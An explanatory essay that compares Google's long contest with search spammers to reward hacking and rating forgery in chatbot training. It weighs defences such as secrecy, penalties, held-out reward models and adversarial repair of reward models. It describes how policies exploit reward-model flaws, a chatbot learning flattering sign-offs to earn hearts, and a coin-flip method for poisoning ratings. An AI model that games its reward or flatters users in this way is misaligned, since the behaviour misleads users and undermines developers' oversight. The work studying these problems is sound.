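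Collecting more ratings would not expose a reward-seeking model as long as the behaviour people want also scores well. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against such a model's bad behaviour may only teach it more about what the grader rewards. To find such a model, a developer has to create cases where what the grader rewards appears to differ from what the developer wants.

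## Secret rules, penalties and the long contest over search rankings

Site owners have tried to work out what Google rewards since it began ranking their pages. Google can respond by detecting false signals and by changing what site owners stand to lose or gain by cheating.

### Links and articles that stopped paying

By 2005 spammers were filling blog comments with links to their own sites. Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) introduced "nofollow", a label that blog software could add to the code of links in comments. Google would give these links no credit when ranking websites, but would not count them against anyone either.

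Software developer Simon Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, welcomed nofollow as a way to fight "the economics of comment spam". He also passed on another blogger's prediction that spammers would carry on in the hope of hitting an undefended blog. The prediction was right. According to Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*, most comments on Google's own blog for site owners were off-topic or spam, and few blogs still allowed comments.

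Nofollow lowered the value of a spam comment without raising its cost, which was already close to zero. Suppose a script posts a million comments for $100, and each link that earns credit is worth one cent. If 95% of blogs use nofollow, the spammer's return falls from $10,000 to $500, which is still five times the cost. Checking which blogs use nofollow could cost more than posting to all of them.

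Content farms attracted search traffic without needing forged links by publishing large numbers of cheap articles on whatever people searched for. In February 2011 Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) announced a change, later known as Panda, that lowered the rank of sites with copied or unhelpful content and noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. The main targets were sites such as Demand Media's eHow, which published both solid and poor articles, according to the technology magazine eWeek. Because Panda lowered the rank of sites, a publisher's cheap articles could now reduce visits to its better ones.

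Google checked Panda against data it had not used to build the algorithm. A week earlier, it had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda dealt with 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. This was a good test of whether Panda caught sites that users disliked, but it could not show how many good sites Panda lowered by mistake.

eWeek reported that when Google extended Panda to all its English-language users, it also added new signals from user feedback to the ranking. Once feedback helps to set a ranking, it can no longer serve as an independent check on that ranking, and people have a reason to submit false complaints about their competitors.

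Publishers responded by trying to work out what Panda measured. In *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011), Google complained that some had "fixated" on the change and advised them to think about their visitors instead.

### Punishing a site for its links

The next major change, Penguin, targeted link schemes and other spam in April 2012. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) estimated that ordinary users might notice a difference in 3.1% of English searches and 5% of Polish ones, because Polish results contained more spam. Penguin lowered the rank of sites that Google believed were breaking its rules. A site owner who bought links therefore risked losing existing visitors as well as the money spent on the links.

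A penalty can deter cheating even when detection is poor. Suppose a set of links costs $1,000 and brings in $5,000 if Google misses it. If Google merely ignores the links it catches, buying them stops being profitable once Google catches more than 80%. If being caught also costs the site $2,000 in lost business, that threshold falls to about 57%.

But anyone can link to a site, and Google often can't tell who paid for a link. A competitor could therefore spend the $1,000 on obviously bad links to someone else's site and cause the $2,000 loss. This tactic is called negative SEO, after "search engine optimization", the term for trying to rank higher. Honest owners had to check their incoming links for suspicious ones and list those in a "disavow file" to ask Google to ignore them.

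Google announced in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016) that Penguin would devalue spam instead of lowering the rank of a whole site. Search Engine Roundtable explained that a site with bad links might now drop by one page of results instead of ten, because it would lose only the benefit of those links. Google also began updating Penguin's data continuously. Previously, it had refreshed the list of affected sites only from time to time, so an owner who had removed the bad links could wait a long time for the site to recover.

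Ignoring bad links makes it largely pointless to plant them on a rival, but it also makes buying links less risky. In the example, Google would again have to catch 80% of the bought links.

A chatbot company faces the same choice if it discovers that fake accounts have been praising a brand of running shoe. If it trains its model to avoid the brand, rival manufacturers will have a reason to buy fake praise for that brand. Deleting the ratings and closing the accounts would not give them that reason.

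### Borrowed reputations

In March 2024 Google banned three practices that it said were becoming more popular. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) describes one as "expired domain abuse", which means buying a lapsed address, such as that of a former medical site, and filling it with casino pages. Another, "scaled content abuse", means producing many unhelpful pages in order to rank well. An earlier rule had covered automatically generated text. The new rule depends on the purpose of the pages, because it was no longer always clear whether a person or a program had written them.

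In the third practice, "site reputation abuse", a trusted site publishes another company's pages so that the pages benefit from the site's high rank. For example, a university site might carry reviews of payday loans. Defences that look for fake links or untrusted sites are of little use here because the host's reputation is real.

Google enforced this last policy by hand from May 2024. At first it exempted pages that the host site had been closely involved in producing. Publishers and their partners then used licensing agreements, partial ownership and other complicated arrangements. In November Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) removed the exemption. In December Google added a warning that moving the pages elsewhere on the same site could bring broader penalties.

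Other operators bought old news brands and filled them with gambling links, according to PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026). In March 2026 an investigation into one such case briefly disappeared from Google after someone filed a false copyright complaint. Like planted links, the false complaint turned a procedure for punishing misconduct into a way to harm someone else.

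European publishers complained that the policy was costing them legitimate business, and the European Commission opened an investigation in November 2025. Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), penalties stopped affecting searches in the European Economic Area on August 30, 2026. Google may instead rank the offending section separately, so the section gradually loses the benefit of the host's reputation. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed the end of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers".

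This resembles the change to Penguin, but the argument for it is different. A publisher controls what appears on its own site, so a rival would find it much harder to trigger the penalty. Europe objected that the penalty itself was unfair. Google still applies penalties elsewhere, so researchers could compare the same sites in both regions to see whether penalties deter anything that losing borrowed reputation does not.

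### For and against secrecy

Google did not name the specific signals in its 2012 announcement of Penguin because it did not want to give people a way to game its results. This is a reasonable concern about any signal that is easier to fake than to earn. For example, if a site owner knew that Google distrusted pages with more than 50 outgoing links, they could stop at 49 without improving the page.

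Secrecy also makes experiments harder. Spammers can still try a trick on a disposable site and watch its rank, but they may have to wait weeks, and the rank may have changed for some other reason. Google appears to have made such tests harder still. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that since September 2026 Google has shown altered results to suspected rank trackers, programs that record where sites appear. One tracking company found alterations in 8% of its pages. Ahrefs, which sells search data, put the figure at 5–20%, depending on the provider. Honest site owners use rank trackers too, so the altered results can also mislead them. Huang and colleagues had proposed a similar defence for AI leaderboards.

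Secrecy can be harder on honest owners than on spammers. A spammer with hundreds of disposable sites can learn the rules by experimenting, even if most of the sites are lost along the way. A shop owner with only one site can't take that risk, and may not know why the site has lost half its visitors. Google acknowledged in 2012 that some of the sites Penguin affected might not look like spam without expert analysis.

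Outsiders also can't tell whether a secret system favours its owner or works as well as the owner claims. Competition authorities also object because Google's records of what users do help it rank pages, and rivals can't collect as much data. In 2025, a US court ordered Google to share some of its user data with competitors. In July 2026, the European Commission adopted a decision requiring Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines.

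Google's argument about spammers applies less strongly to this kind of sharing, because records of searches and clicks do not reveal the formula that turns clicks into ranks, and the data goes to competitors instead of the public. A leak could still help a forger by showing which searches have so little traffic that a few bought clicks would outnumber the real ones. Leaving rare searches out of the shared data would reduce this risk but make the data less useful to competitors.

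Google could also explain what it forbids without revealing how it detects violations. In August 2026 it published four factors it uses to identify site reputation abuse, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. Site owners can then argue about those factors in an appeal. A confidential audit, like Tuzhilin's examination of Google's click filters, could test the detection methods without making them public.

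### Setting the bar higher to allow for cheating

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, make the opposite assumption, that everyone knows the rule. They treat the problem as a game in which the designer first announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then changes how they appear under the rule if acceptance is worth the expense or effort. The designer should choose the rule that will work best after people react to it.

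Suppose the true quality of 100 sites is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a search engine wants to promote those above 60. It sees only a score, which starts equal to true quality, but any site can raise its score for $100 a point. Promotion is worth $2,000, so a site will buy up to 20 points. If the search engine sets the cutoff at a score of 60, every site with a true quality above 40 gets promoted. If it raises the cutoff to 80, only sites with a true quality above 60 get promoted, as it wanted.

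Good sites pay for this accuracy. With the bar at 60, the 20 sites between 40 and 60 spend an average of $1,000 each on fake points, or $20,000 in total. With the bar at 80, those sites give up, and the 20 sites between 60 and 80 have to spend the same total to get the promotion they deserve. Searchers gain nothing from the spending itself.

The result is worse if some sites can cheat more cheaply than others. A professional spammer who pays $50 a point can buy 40 points, so the spammer's site can clear the higher bar with a true quality just above 40. A volunteer who must pay $200 a point can buy only 10, so the volunteer's site needs a true quality of 70, and a site that refuses to cheat needs 80.

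Making fake points more expensive works better. If every site had to pay $400 a point, none would buy more than five. The search engine could then lower the bar to 65, and good sites would waste only $5,000 in total.

Similarly, a chatbot company might give less weight to all praise for commercial products because it expects some to be fake. This would hurt a good product most if its maker had bought no ratings.

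### Did search results get better?

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) followed 7,392 searches for product reviews, from "best headphones" to "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage (which passes on Google's results), first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking in that time.

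Only a small share of product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks or buys, but most high-ranking reviews in the search engines had them. On average, higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links, longer text and simpler, more repetitive language. These patterns were very regular across millions of results but too weak to predict where any one page would rank.

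Google's updates reduced spam, but only temporarily. Over the year, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam, while the quality of the text declined in all three search engines, according to the passage that Search Engine Roundtable quotes. The study did not quite find that Google had got worse, although some news headlines presented it as proof of that. Bevendorff and colleagues did conclude that search engines seem to be losing the contest.

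For comparison, the researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, an academic search engine that uses the word-matching formula BM25 on a collection of 200 million popular pages. ChatNoir returned much less affiliate content and spam. Hardly anyone has a financial reason to design pages to rank well on ChatNoir, so this result doesn't show that BM25 resists spam better. If Google switched to BM25, spammers would start designing their pages for it.

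The study measured signs of low quality, not whether the pages had helped people. An affiliate link by itself is also a poor sign of spam, since good review sites can earn commissions too. The two main researchers sorted the most common sites by hand and agreed on only about three quarters of them, disagreeing most often about whether a site was a magazine or a content farm.

Google reported a larger improvement after its 2024 changes, estimating in *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) that these and earlier efforts since 2022 had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. Outsiders can't repeat this estimate without knowing what Google counted.

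*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) is less encouraging. On average, only 36% of the pages that Google returned for a search in October 2023 still appeared in the results in March 2024. But three general ranking updates and two spam updates during the study seem to have had little effect on the average quality of the sites, so Google was evidently replacing many pages with others of similar quality. This finding and Google's figure can both be true, because quality may have improved for particular kinds of search without changing the average much, and Google's figure may come from different searches.

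Comparisons between search engines add little evidence. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) tested 1,467 questions about the programming language Python in October 2023. Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers vote on answers, was the top result for 61% of the questions on Bing and 19% on Google. The test assumes that Stack Overflow has the best answers, and one month's data can't show a trend. Hardly anyone has measured search quality over time, according to the paper.

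The evidence suggests that Google's defences reduce spam only temporarily. Google released its third spam update of 2026 in August and another in September. Much of what ranks well now is real content of poor quality, which is harder to define as spam than a link farm. Manipulators have also begun to target AI systems that search the web and write an answer. Spammers used to need people to visit their pages, but *GEOHunter* (2026) notes that manipulating these systems requires no readers.

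### Why hiding the reward does not hide it for long

A policy normally has no access to the workings of the reward model that scores it, just as site owners can't see Google's ranking formula. This secrecy protects the reward model much less than it protects Google, because training gives the policy a score for every answer it writes.

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives an extra 0.05 points to answers that contain a certain phrase, while other differences between answers make scores vary by about one point. Someone who compared 100 answers with the phrase to 100 without it would probably miss the bonus, because chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.14 points. With 500,000 answers of each kind, chance would typically produce a difference of only about 0.002 points, so the bonus would be 25 times larger. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers slightly more likely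 at each step, so even a small advantage adds up over many steps, although the algorithm never compares the two groups explicitly.

For the same reason, adding random noise to the scores would help little, although altered results may confuse a rank tracker. Even if the developer added noise as large as the natural variation in scores, the bonus would still be about 18 times larger than chance.

To keep a reward secret from a policy, a developer therefore has to withhold the scores. For example, the developer can set aside a second reward model and use it only to choose between finished versions of the policy. Choosing one of 16 versions reveals at most four bits, whereas ordinary training may use a million scores. The reward will still gradually stop being secret if the developer uses the held-out model too often.

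A held-out reward model also has to make different mistakes from the reward model used in training. Google's first check of Panda was useful because Google had not used the data on blocked sites in the ranking. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update lacked this independence, but Meta's two reward models were different enough to give conflicting results for version 12.

A developer could also rotate several reward models during training. If the developer switches slowly, the policy can exploit each model in turn. If the developer switches at every step, the policy effectively learns from their average. Suppose a trick earns one extra point from one of five reward models but makes the answer 0.3 points worse according to all five. On average it gains 0.2 points and loses 0.3, so it lowers the reward. A trick that works on all five still gains a full point.

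Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, have the same limitation. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies found ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

Discouraging cheating is also harder in training than in search. A spammer has to buy fake links, while an honest site can get links for free. The closest equivalent in training is the penalty for moving the policy away from the starting model, but that penalty applies to real improvements as well as tricks.

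Secrecy may matter differently for models that reason about how developers score them, like the later versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested. Such a model could use a leaked description of its reward to exploit a weakness without first finding it by trial and error.

### Finding a reward model's mistakes before the policy does

A policy will probably find a reward model's weaknesses, so a developer can look for them first. In a method called Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia and Georgia Tech train a separate policy to attack the reward model, then use the successful attacks as training data.

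The attacker looks for answers that the target reward model, R₁, scores well and a second one, R₂, scores badly. For a prompt x and an answer y, its reward is

R₁(x, y) − λ × R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

T(x) is the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers, and C is a constant that makes any answer below that average a failure. In the experiments λ was between 8 and 12, so the attacker's reward depends mostly on finding answers that the second model scores low. With λ = 10, an answer that both models score at 0.5 earns −4.5, while one that the target scores at 1 and the second model scores at −2 earns 21.

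The researchers attacked three leading reward models. The table shows how often judges preferred another answer that the reward model had scored lower.

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Human judges found that simply training a policy against the reward model for too long produced successful attacks only 18–24% of the time.

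To repair a reward model, the researchers paired about 1,000 of these bad answers with ordinary answers to the same prompts, labelled the ordinary ones as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch on the original data plus these pairs. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

In tests with real preference data and 8-billion-parameter models, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. The method used three times as much processor time, 672 hours instead of 224. In a simulated test, it only slightly improved the best policy, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before it went wrong. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

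No person has to check the new pairs, which saves money but means some labels will be wrong. For Nemotron 340B, human judges did not find the attacker's answer worse in about a fifth of cases. Disagreement between reward models was a good sign of a bad answer only when it was large, and among ordinary answers it had almost no relation to quality.

The attacks also rarely worked on a different reward model, but this is weaker evidence for rotating reward models than it might seem, because the result is partly built into the method. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked Skywork and Nemotron 340B, their attacker was set up to find answers that a second model, Llama-Nemotron, would score badly.

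For the same reason, Adv-RM can't find a mistake that both reward models share. If both have learned from users who like flattery, both will score a flattering answer highly, and the attacker will get little reward for writing one. The developer would need a second reward model trained on something other than those users' approval, such as the judgements of experts who have checked the answers.

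## Does the argument from search to reward models go through?

In 2010 the computer scientists Alexandros Marinos and Paul Krause argued that Google's trouble with spam was a small, real example of a problem that people had mostly illustrated with thought experiments about future AI. They called the problem optimization by proxy. An algorithm can't measure the quality its designers care about, so it measures something easier to measure that usually accompanies that quality. This works until people who want a different result control part of the data.

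A newly hatched herring gull pecks at its mother's beak to be fed, but it reacts even more strongly to a long red stick. Nothing in nature exploits this, so the chick's rule for finding the beak works well. Search engines have an equivalent weakness, which link farms do exploit.

Marinos and Krause also put the point in terms of probability. Good pages attract links, but a search engine needs to reason in the other direction, from many links to a good page. By Bayes' rule, the answer depends partly on how common good pages are. Suppose half of all pages are good, and 80% of good pages and 10% of bad ones have many links. A page with many links is then good with a probability of

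(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89%

If spammers create bad pages until only one page in ten is good, the chance that a page with many links is good falls to 47%. If they also buy enough links for 60% of bad pages to have many, it falls to 13%. Marinos and Krause emphasised the growing share of pages that are bad, but forged links also increase the share of bad pages that have many links.

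The same arithmetic applies to a policy, with answers in place of pages. Training changes the mix of answers the reward model scores. A high score can be a reliable sign of a good answer at the start of training and become unreliable later, even if nobody has tampered with a rating.

Marinos and Krause also claimed that manipulators can put more effort into each page than the judge can. One content farm paid writers about $5 an article and expected them to produce five an hour, or 12 minutes of work on each. Google had billions of pages to judge and could give each very little attention, so it could catch only common and obvious tricks. But it made the final decision and could surprise the manipulators.

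### Feedback that publishers don't control

A Google employee who did not work on search replied in an online discussion that publishers don't control Google's records of what users do. Google could therefore use those records to estimate whether people liked its results, spot manipulation afterwards, and find ranking changes that would have prevented it.

Marinos agreed that user data was valuable but asked how Google could know it came from real users, especially for rare searches. The employee suspected that most cheats would give up and use easier methods. In a follow-up, *Beyond Optimization by Proxy*, Marinos predicted that user data would defeat amateurs but make cheating more profitable for professionals with networks of hacked computers and sites. Both had a point, since Google came to rely heavily on user data and some businesses now sell clicks by real people.

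Like a publisher, a policy can't press thumbs-up itself, but it writes the text that the user reads just before deciding whether to. When Han and colleagues rewarded a chatbot too strongly for predicted heart reactions, it began ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model had probably learned to favor such lines from sincere hearts at the end of friendly conversations, so checking the records for fraud would not have helped.

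### Do cheap AI judges change the balance?

In 2010 a search engine could not afford to examine every page closely. No program could have judged the pages well either, and when a reader pointed this out, Marinos agreed that defining quality was the harder problem. Language models have made both problems easier. If an AI judge can read an article and check its main claims for one cent, a search engine can afford to examine articles that cost $5 each to write. But the same models can also write an article for one cent, and the search engine has to check honest pages as well as spam.

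Better judges make it easier to reward substance as well as filter out tricks. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) models AI search as a repeated game between a platform and the people who want it to cite their pages. It proposes rewarding factual content that sources support and penalising suspected manipulation. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) suggests raising manipulators' computing costs and rewarding sites that behave well over time.

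In training, the same company pays to train the policy and to check its answers. Han and colleagues trained their policy for roughly 10,000 steps, with 128 examples per step and four candidate answers per example, which would come to about five million answers. The reward model for hearts had learned from a million examples, at most 100,000 of which had a heart. The policy had many chances to find a weakness in the reward model only because Meta paid for them. At one cent per answer, an AI judge could have reviewed all five million for about $50,000.

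However, an AI judge can learn to exploit its own training reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training judges to write critiques like those of human reviewers. When the reward depended on how many of the humans' points a judge covered, the judge wrote far too many critiques. When the reward also penalized irrelevant points, the judge eventually learned to repeat the same critique, and its verdicts got worse. More computation can help a judge check facts, but it can't determine whether a user needed comfort or criticism.

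### Four premises

Marinos and Krause mainly wanted to show how proxies fail. To conclude that AI developers can borrow search engines' defences, one needs four premises:

1. Signs of approval are informative because people give them for their own reasons.
2. Once a score built on those signs is worth raising, someone will produce the signs without the quality.
3. Search engines contained this problem with checked seed sets, detection, penalties and secrecy.
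4. Reward models have the features that those defences need.

The first two premises are that reward models and search engines share a problem, and the last two are that they can share the solutions.

### Honest ratings can still be careless

People who act for their own reasons have no motive to lie, but they may not have a reason to pay attention either. Someone who links to a bad page risks looking foolish to visitors. A user who gives a bad response a thumbs-up doesn't run that risk, because other people don't see it.

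Paying raters doesn't guarantee attention. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinions on Reddit, researchers hired online workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more. Several of the most prolific workers still labelled posts without reading them. Employers are often reluctant to reject bad work because workers can review them in return, so the approval rate was itself an unreliable signal of quality. The researchers found the careless workers by comparing labels, since eight people had labelled each post. They removed anyone who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time.

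Other methods also need repeated judgements. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability from pairs of answers that several people judged. It assumes each pair has a true preference, which is doubtful for matters of taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests excluding inconsistent raters or giving them less weight, but warns that exclusion can discard valid judgements.

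A chatbot company can't choose its users' questions or make them rate the same answers twice, as Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out. They propose showing users two answers from different models, one of which is known to be stronger. A user then chooses the stronger model's answer with a probability of

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model. If μ is 70%, a fully attentive user chooses it 70% of the time and someone clicking at random 50%. Starting from even odds, it would take about 36 comparisons from a typical attentive user to reach odds of 20 to 1 that they were not clicking at random. Few users give that many.

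Someone who submits false feedback about only one brand would also pass this test. If the stronger model flatters more, users who always choose the more flattering response will look attentive.

The history of search supports the second premise, since a high rank brings money and site owners can see their rank change. The premise is weaker for outsiders who might forge chatbot ratings, because they can't easily tell whether a forgery has worked. It needs rewording for the policy, because training pushes the score up from the first step, whether or not anyone would pay for a high score. Training can also lead the policy to give worse answers that users sincerely approve of.

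Han and colleagues' experiment shows the trade-off. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Adding predicted hearts at a weight of 0.3 raised the rate of real hearts by 28% but lowered the helpfulness and safety scores. At a weight of 0.1, the rate of real hearts rose by 9.7%, and helpfulness fell less, but safety fell about as much.

### Why the defences worked in search

Search engines have stayed useful, but Google's updates seem to have reduced spam only temporarily, so "contained" overstates their success. The effect of the four defences is also hard to measure, because nobody can compare Google with a version that never used them.

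Much of the work of fighting manipulation depended on people, who chose TrustRank's seeds, investigated suspicious ad clicks and enforced Google's policy on borrowed reputations. The rules were not always clear even within Google, which in February 2009 lowered the rank of its own Japanese subsidiary for paying for online reviews.

How well penalties deterred manipulation also depended on the search engine's market power. *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* describes how Google's algorithm can bring a page millions of readers or leave it in obscurity. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 visitors a day from search engines. If a search engine that supplies 90% of them penalizes the shop, it could lose 900 visitors. If the search engine supplies only 5%, the shop would lose at most 50, and the threat of a penalty might not stop the owner from buying links.

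An AI company has much less power over people who forge ratings. It can close their accounts, but they may not need the chatbot for anything else. Some researchers have designed payments that make honest rating worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical.

### What reward models lack

Links form a public network that outside researchers can study, and a competitor who finds a link farm can report it. Ratings form no such network, and companies keep them in private records, where outsiders can't look for fraud.

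Leaderboards are closer to search because many people vote on the same models. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always help one model, and stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting. They did not test either idea, and they note that a group of voters could still get around these defenses by sharing the work or mixing false votes with honest ones.

A false rating can also affect answers to other prompts. In the MIT experiments, Hillel and colleagues had the attacker tell the model to flip a coin, then give a true statement for heads or a false one for tails. The attacker needed the model to give the false statement sometimes, so that there was something to approve, but not always, because approving it would then have taught the model little.

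After training, the model chose the false statement more often even when the prompt did not mention a coin. For the invented animal, the attack worked better when the attacker added an ordinary question about the animal to the end of the coin prompt. An investigator who looked only at ratings of ordinary questions about the animal would find no sign of the attack.

Google can demote a page by changing its score, but a developer who wants to undo the effect of a false rating has to change the model. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) calls full retraining expensive and proposes tracing bad answers to the training data behind them. The developer would then reduce that data's influence on the reward model and adjust the policy to match. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) finds that such methods in general offer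 little advantage over retraining.

For a large company, finding the false ratings may be harder than paying to retrain without them. One round of Han and colleagues' policy training used 256 processors for one to two days, which would cost about $18,000 to $37,000 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that after someone had manipulated 1% of a training set, retraining without 80% of the manipulated data did not undo the damage. As *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) explains, the retrained model still learns from any unwanted data that nobody has found.

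The missing 20% could matter a great deal for ratings. In the MIT experiments, 100 poisoned examples were enough to influence a small model, so a developer who found 400 out of 500 might still have a problem. But a partial list can still help. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, one method removed the effect of a particular kind of poisoning when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. These experiments did not involve reward models.

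Marinos's preferred remedy was to let many people make decisions locally, so that no single score would be worth attacking. A reward model that serves everyone creates such a score. Separate reward models for each user would limit what someone could gain by forging feedback, but they would also make it easier for a policy to learn which users reward flattery.

### When the developer controls the one doing the gaming

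When the policy games the reward model, the developer can't ban an account or threaten a fine, but it can test the policy in ways that Google could never test spammers. It can run thousands of copies, change one detail of a prompt and compare the answers, or train a copy on different claims about its grader. It can do this before release, whereas Google often discovers a trick only after it has worked.

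These powers help only if someone tests for the right thing. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from Han and colleagues' reward model had a correlation of 0.95 (1 would be perfect) with the change in hearts users gave. The score predicts users' reactions well, but a version that had learned to say loving goodbyes would also score well. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

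After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some models before release and comment on them. Their comments could reveal problems that don't show up in a count of thumbs-ups. However, the people who volunteer may differ from those most likely to be harmed by flattery.

A developer can also return to an earlier version of a model without knowing exactly what went wrong, as OpenAI did. But a rollback discards improvements along with mistakes, and it can't help people who have already acted on bad advice.

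The table shows whether the feature each defence needs is present. E marks entries based on an experiment or a recorded case, and R marks those based on reasoning.

| Defence | Feature it needs | Outside forgery | Gaming by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading trust from a seed set | Sources that endorse one another | No, users don't vouch for one another (R) | No, and the raters may all be honest (R) |
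| Finding accounts that act together | Many accounts approving the same items | Partly on leaderboards (E), rarely for chatbot answers (R) | No, there may be no false accounts (R) |
| Making accounts expensive | A forger who needs many accounts | Often on leaderboards (E), less clear for chatbots, where 100 false ratings can matter (E) | No (R) |
| Penalties | Someone with something to lose | Partly, since forgers can lose accounts but may not need them (R) | No (R) |
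| Secrecy | Few chances to test the rule | Yes, forgers must wait for a new model (R) | No, policies can find weaknesses from scores alone (E) |
| Testing before release | A measure with different mistakes from the reward's | Partly, as general tests missed planted changes (E) | Yes, if someone builds one, as Meta's second reward model showed (E) |
| Removing bad feedback | A nearly complete list of it | Rarely (R) | No, the feedback may be sincere (R) |
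| Returning to an earlier version | A saved model from before the problem | Yes, if the forgery came later (R) | Yes, as with GPT-4o (E) |

If approval of some kind of answer suddenly rises, a developer may not know whether forgers or the policy caused it. The developer could find out by keeping a small random group of users on an older version of the model. If approval of the older version's answers rises too, training can't be the cause, and the developer should examine the accounts behind the ratings. If approval rises only for the new version, the developer should examine how training has changed the policy's answers.
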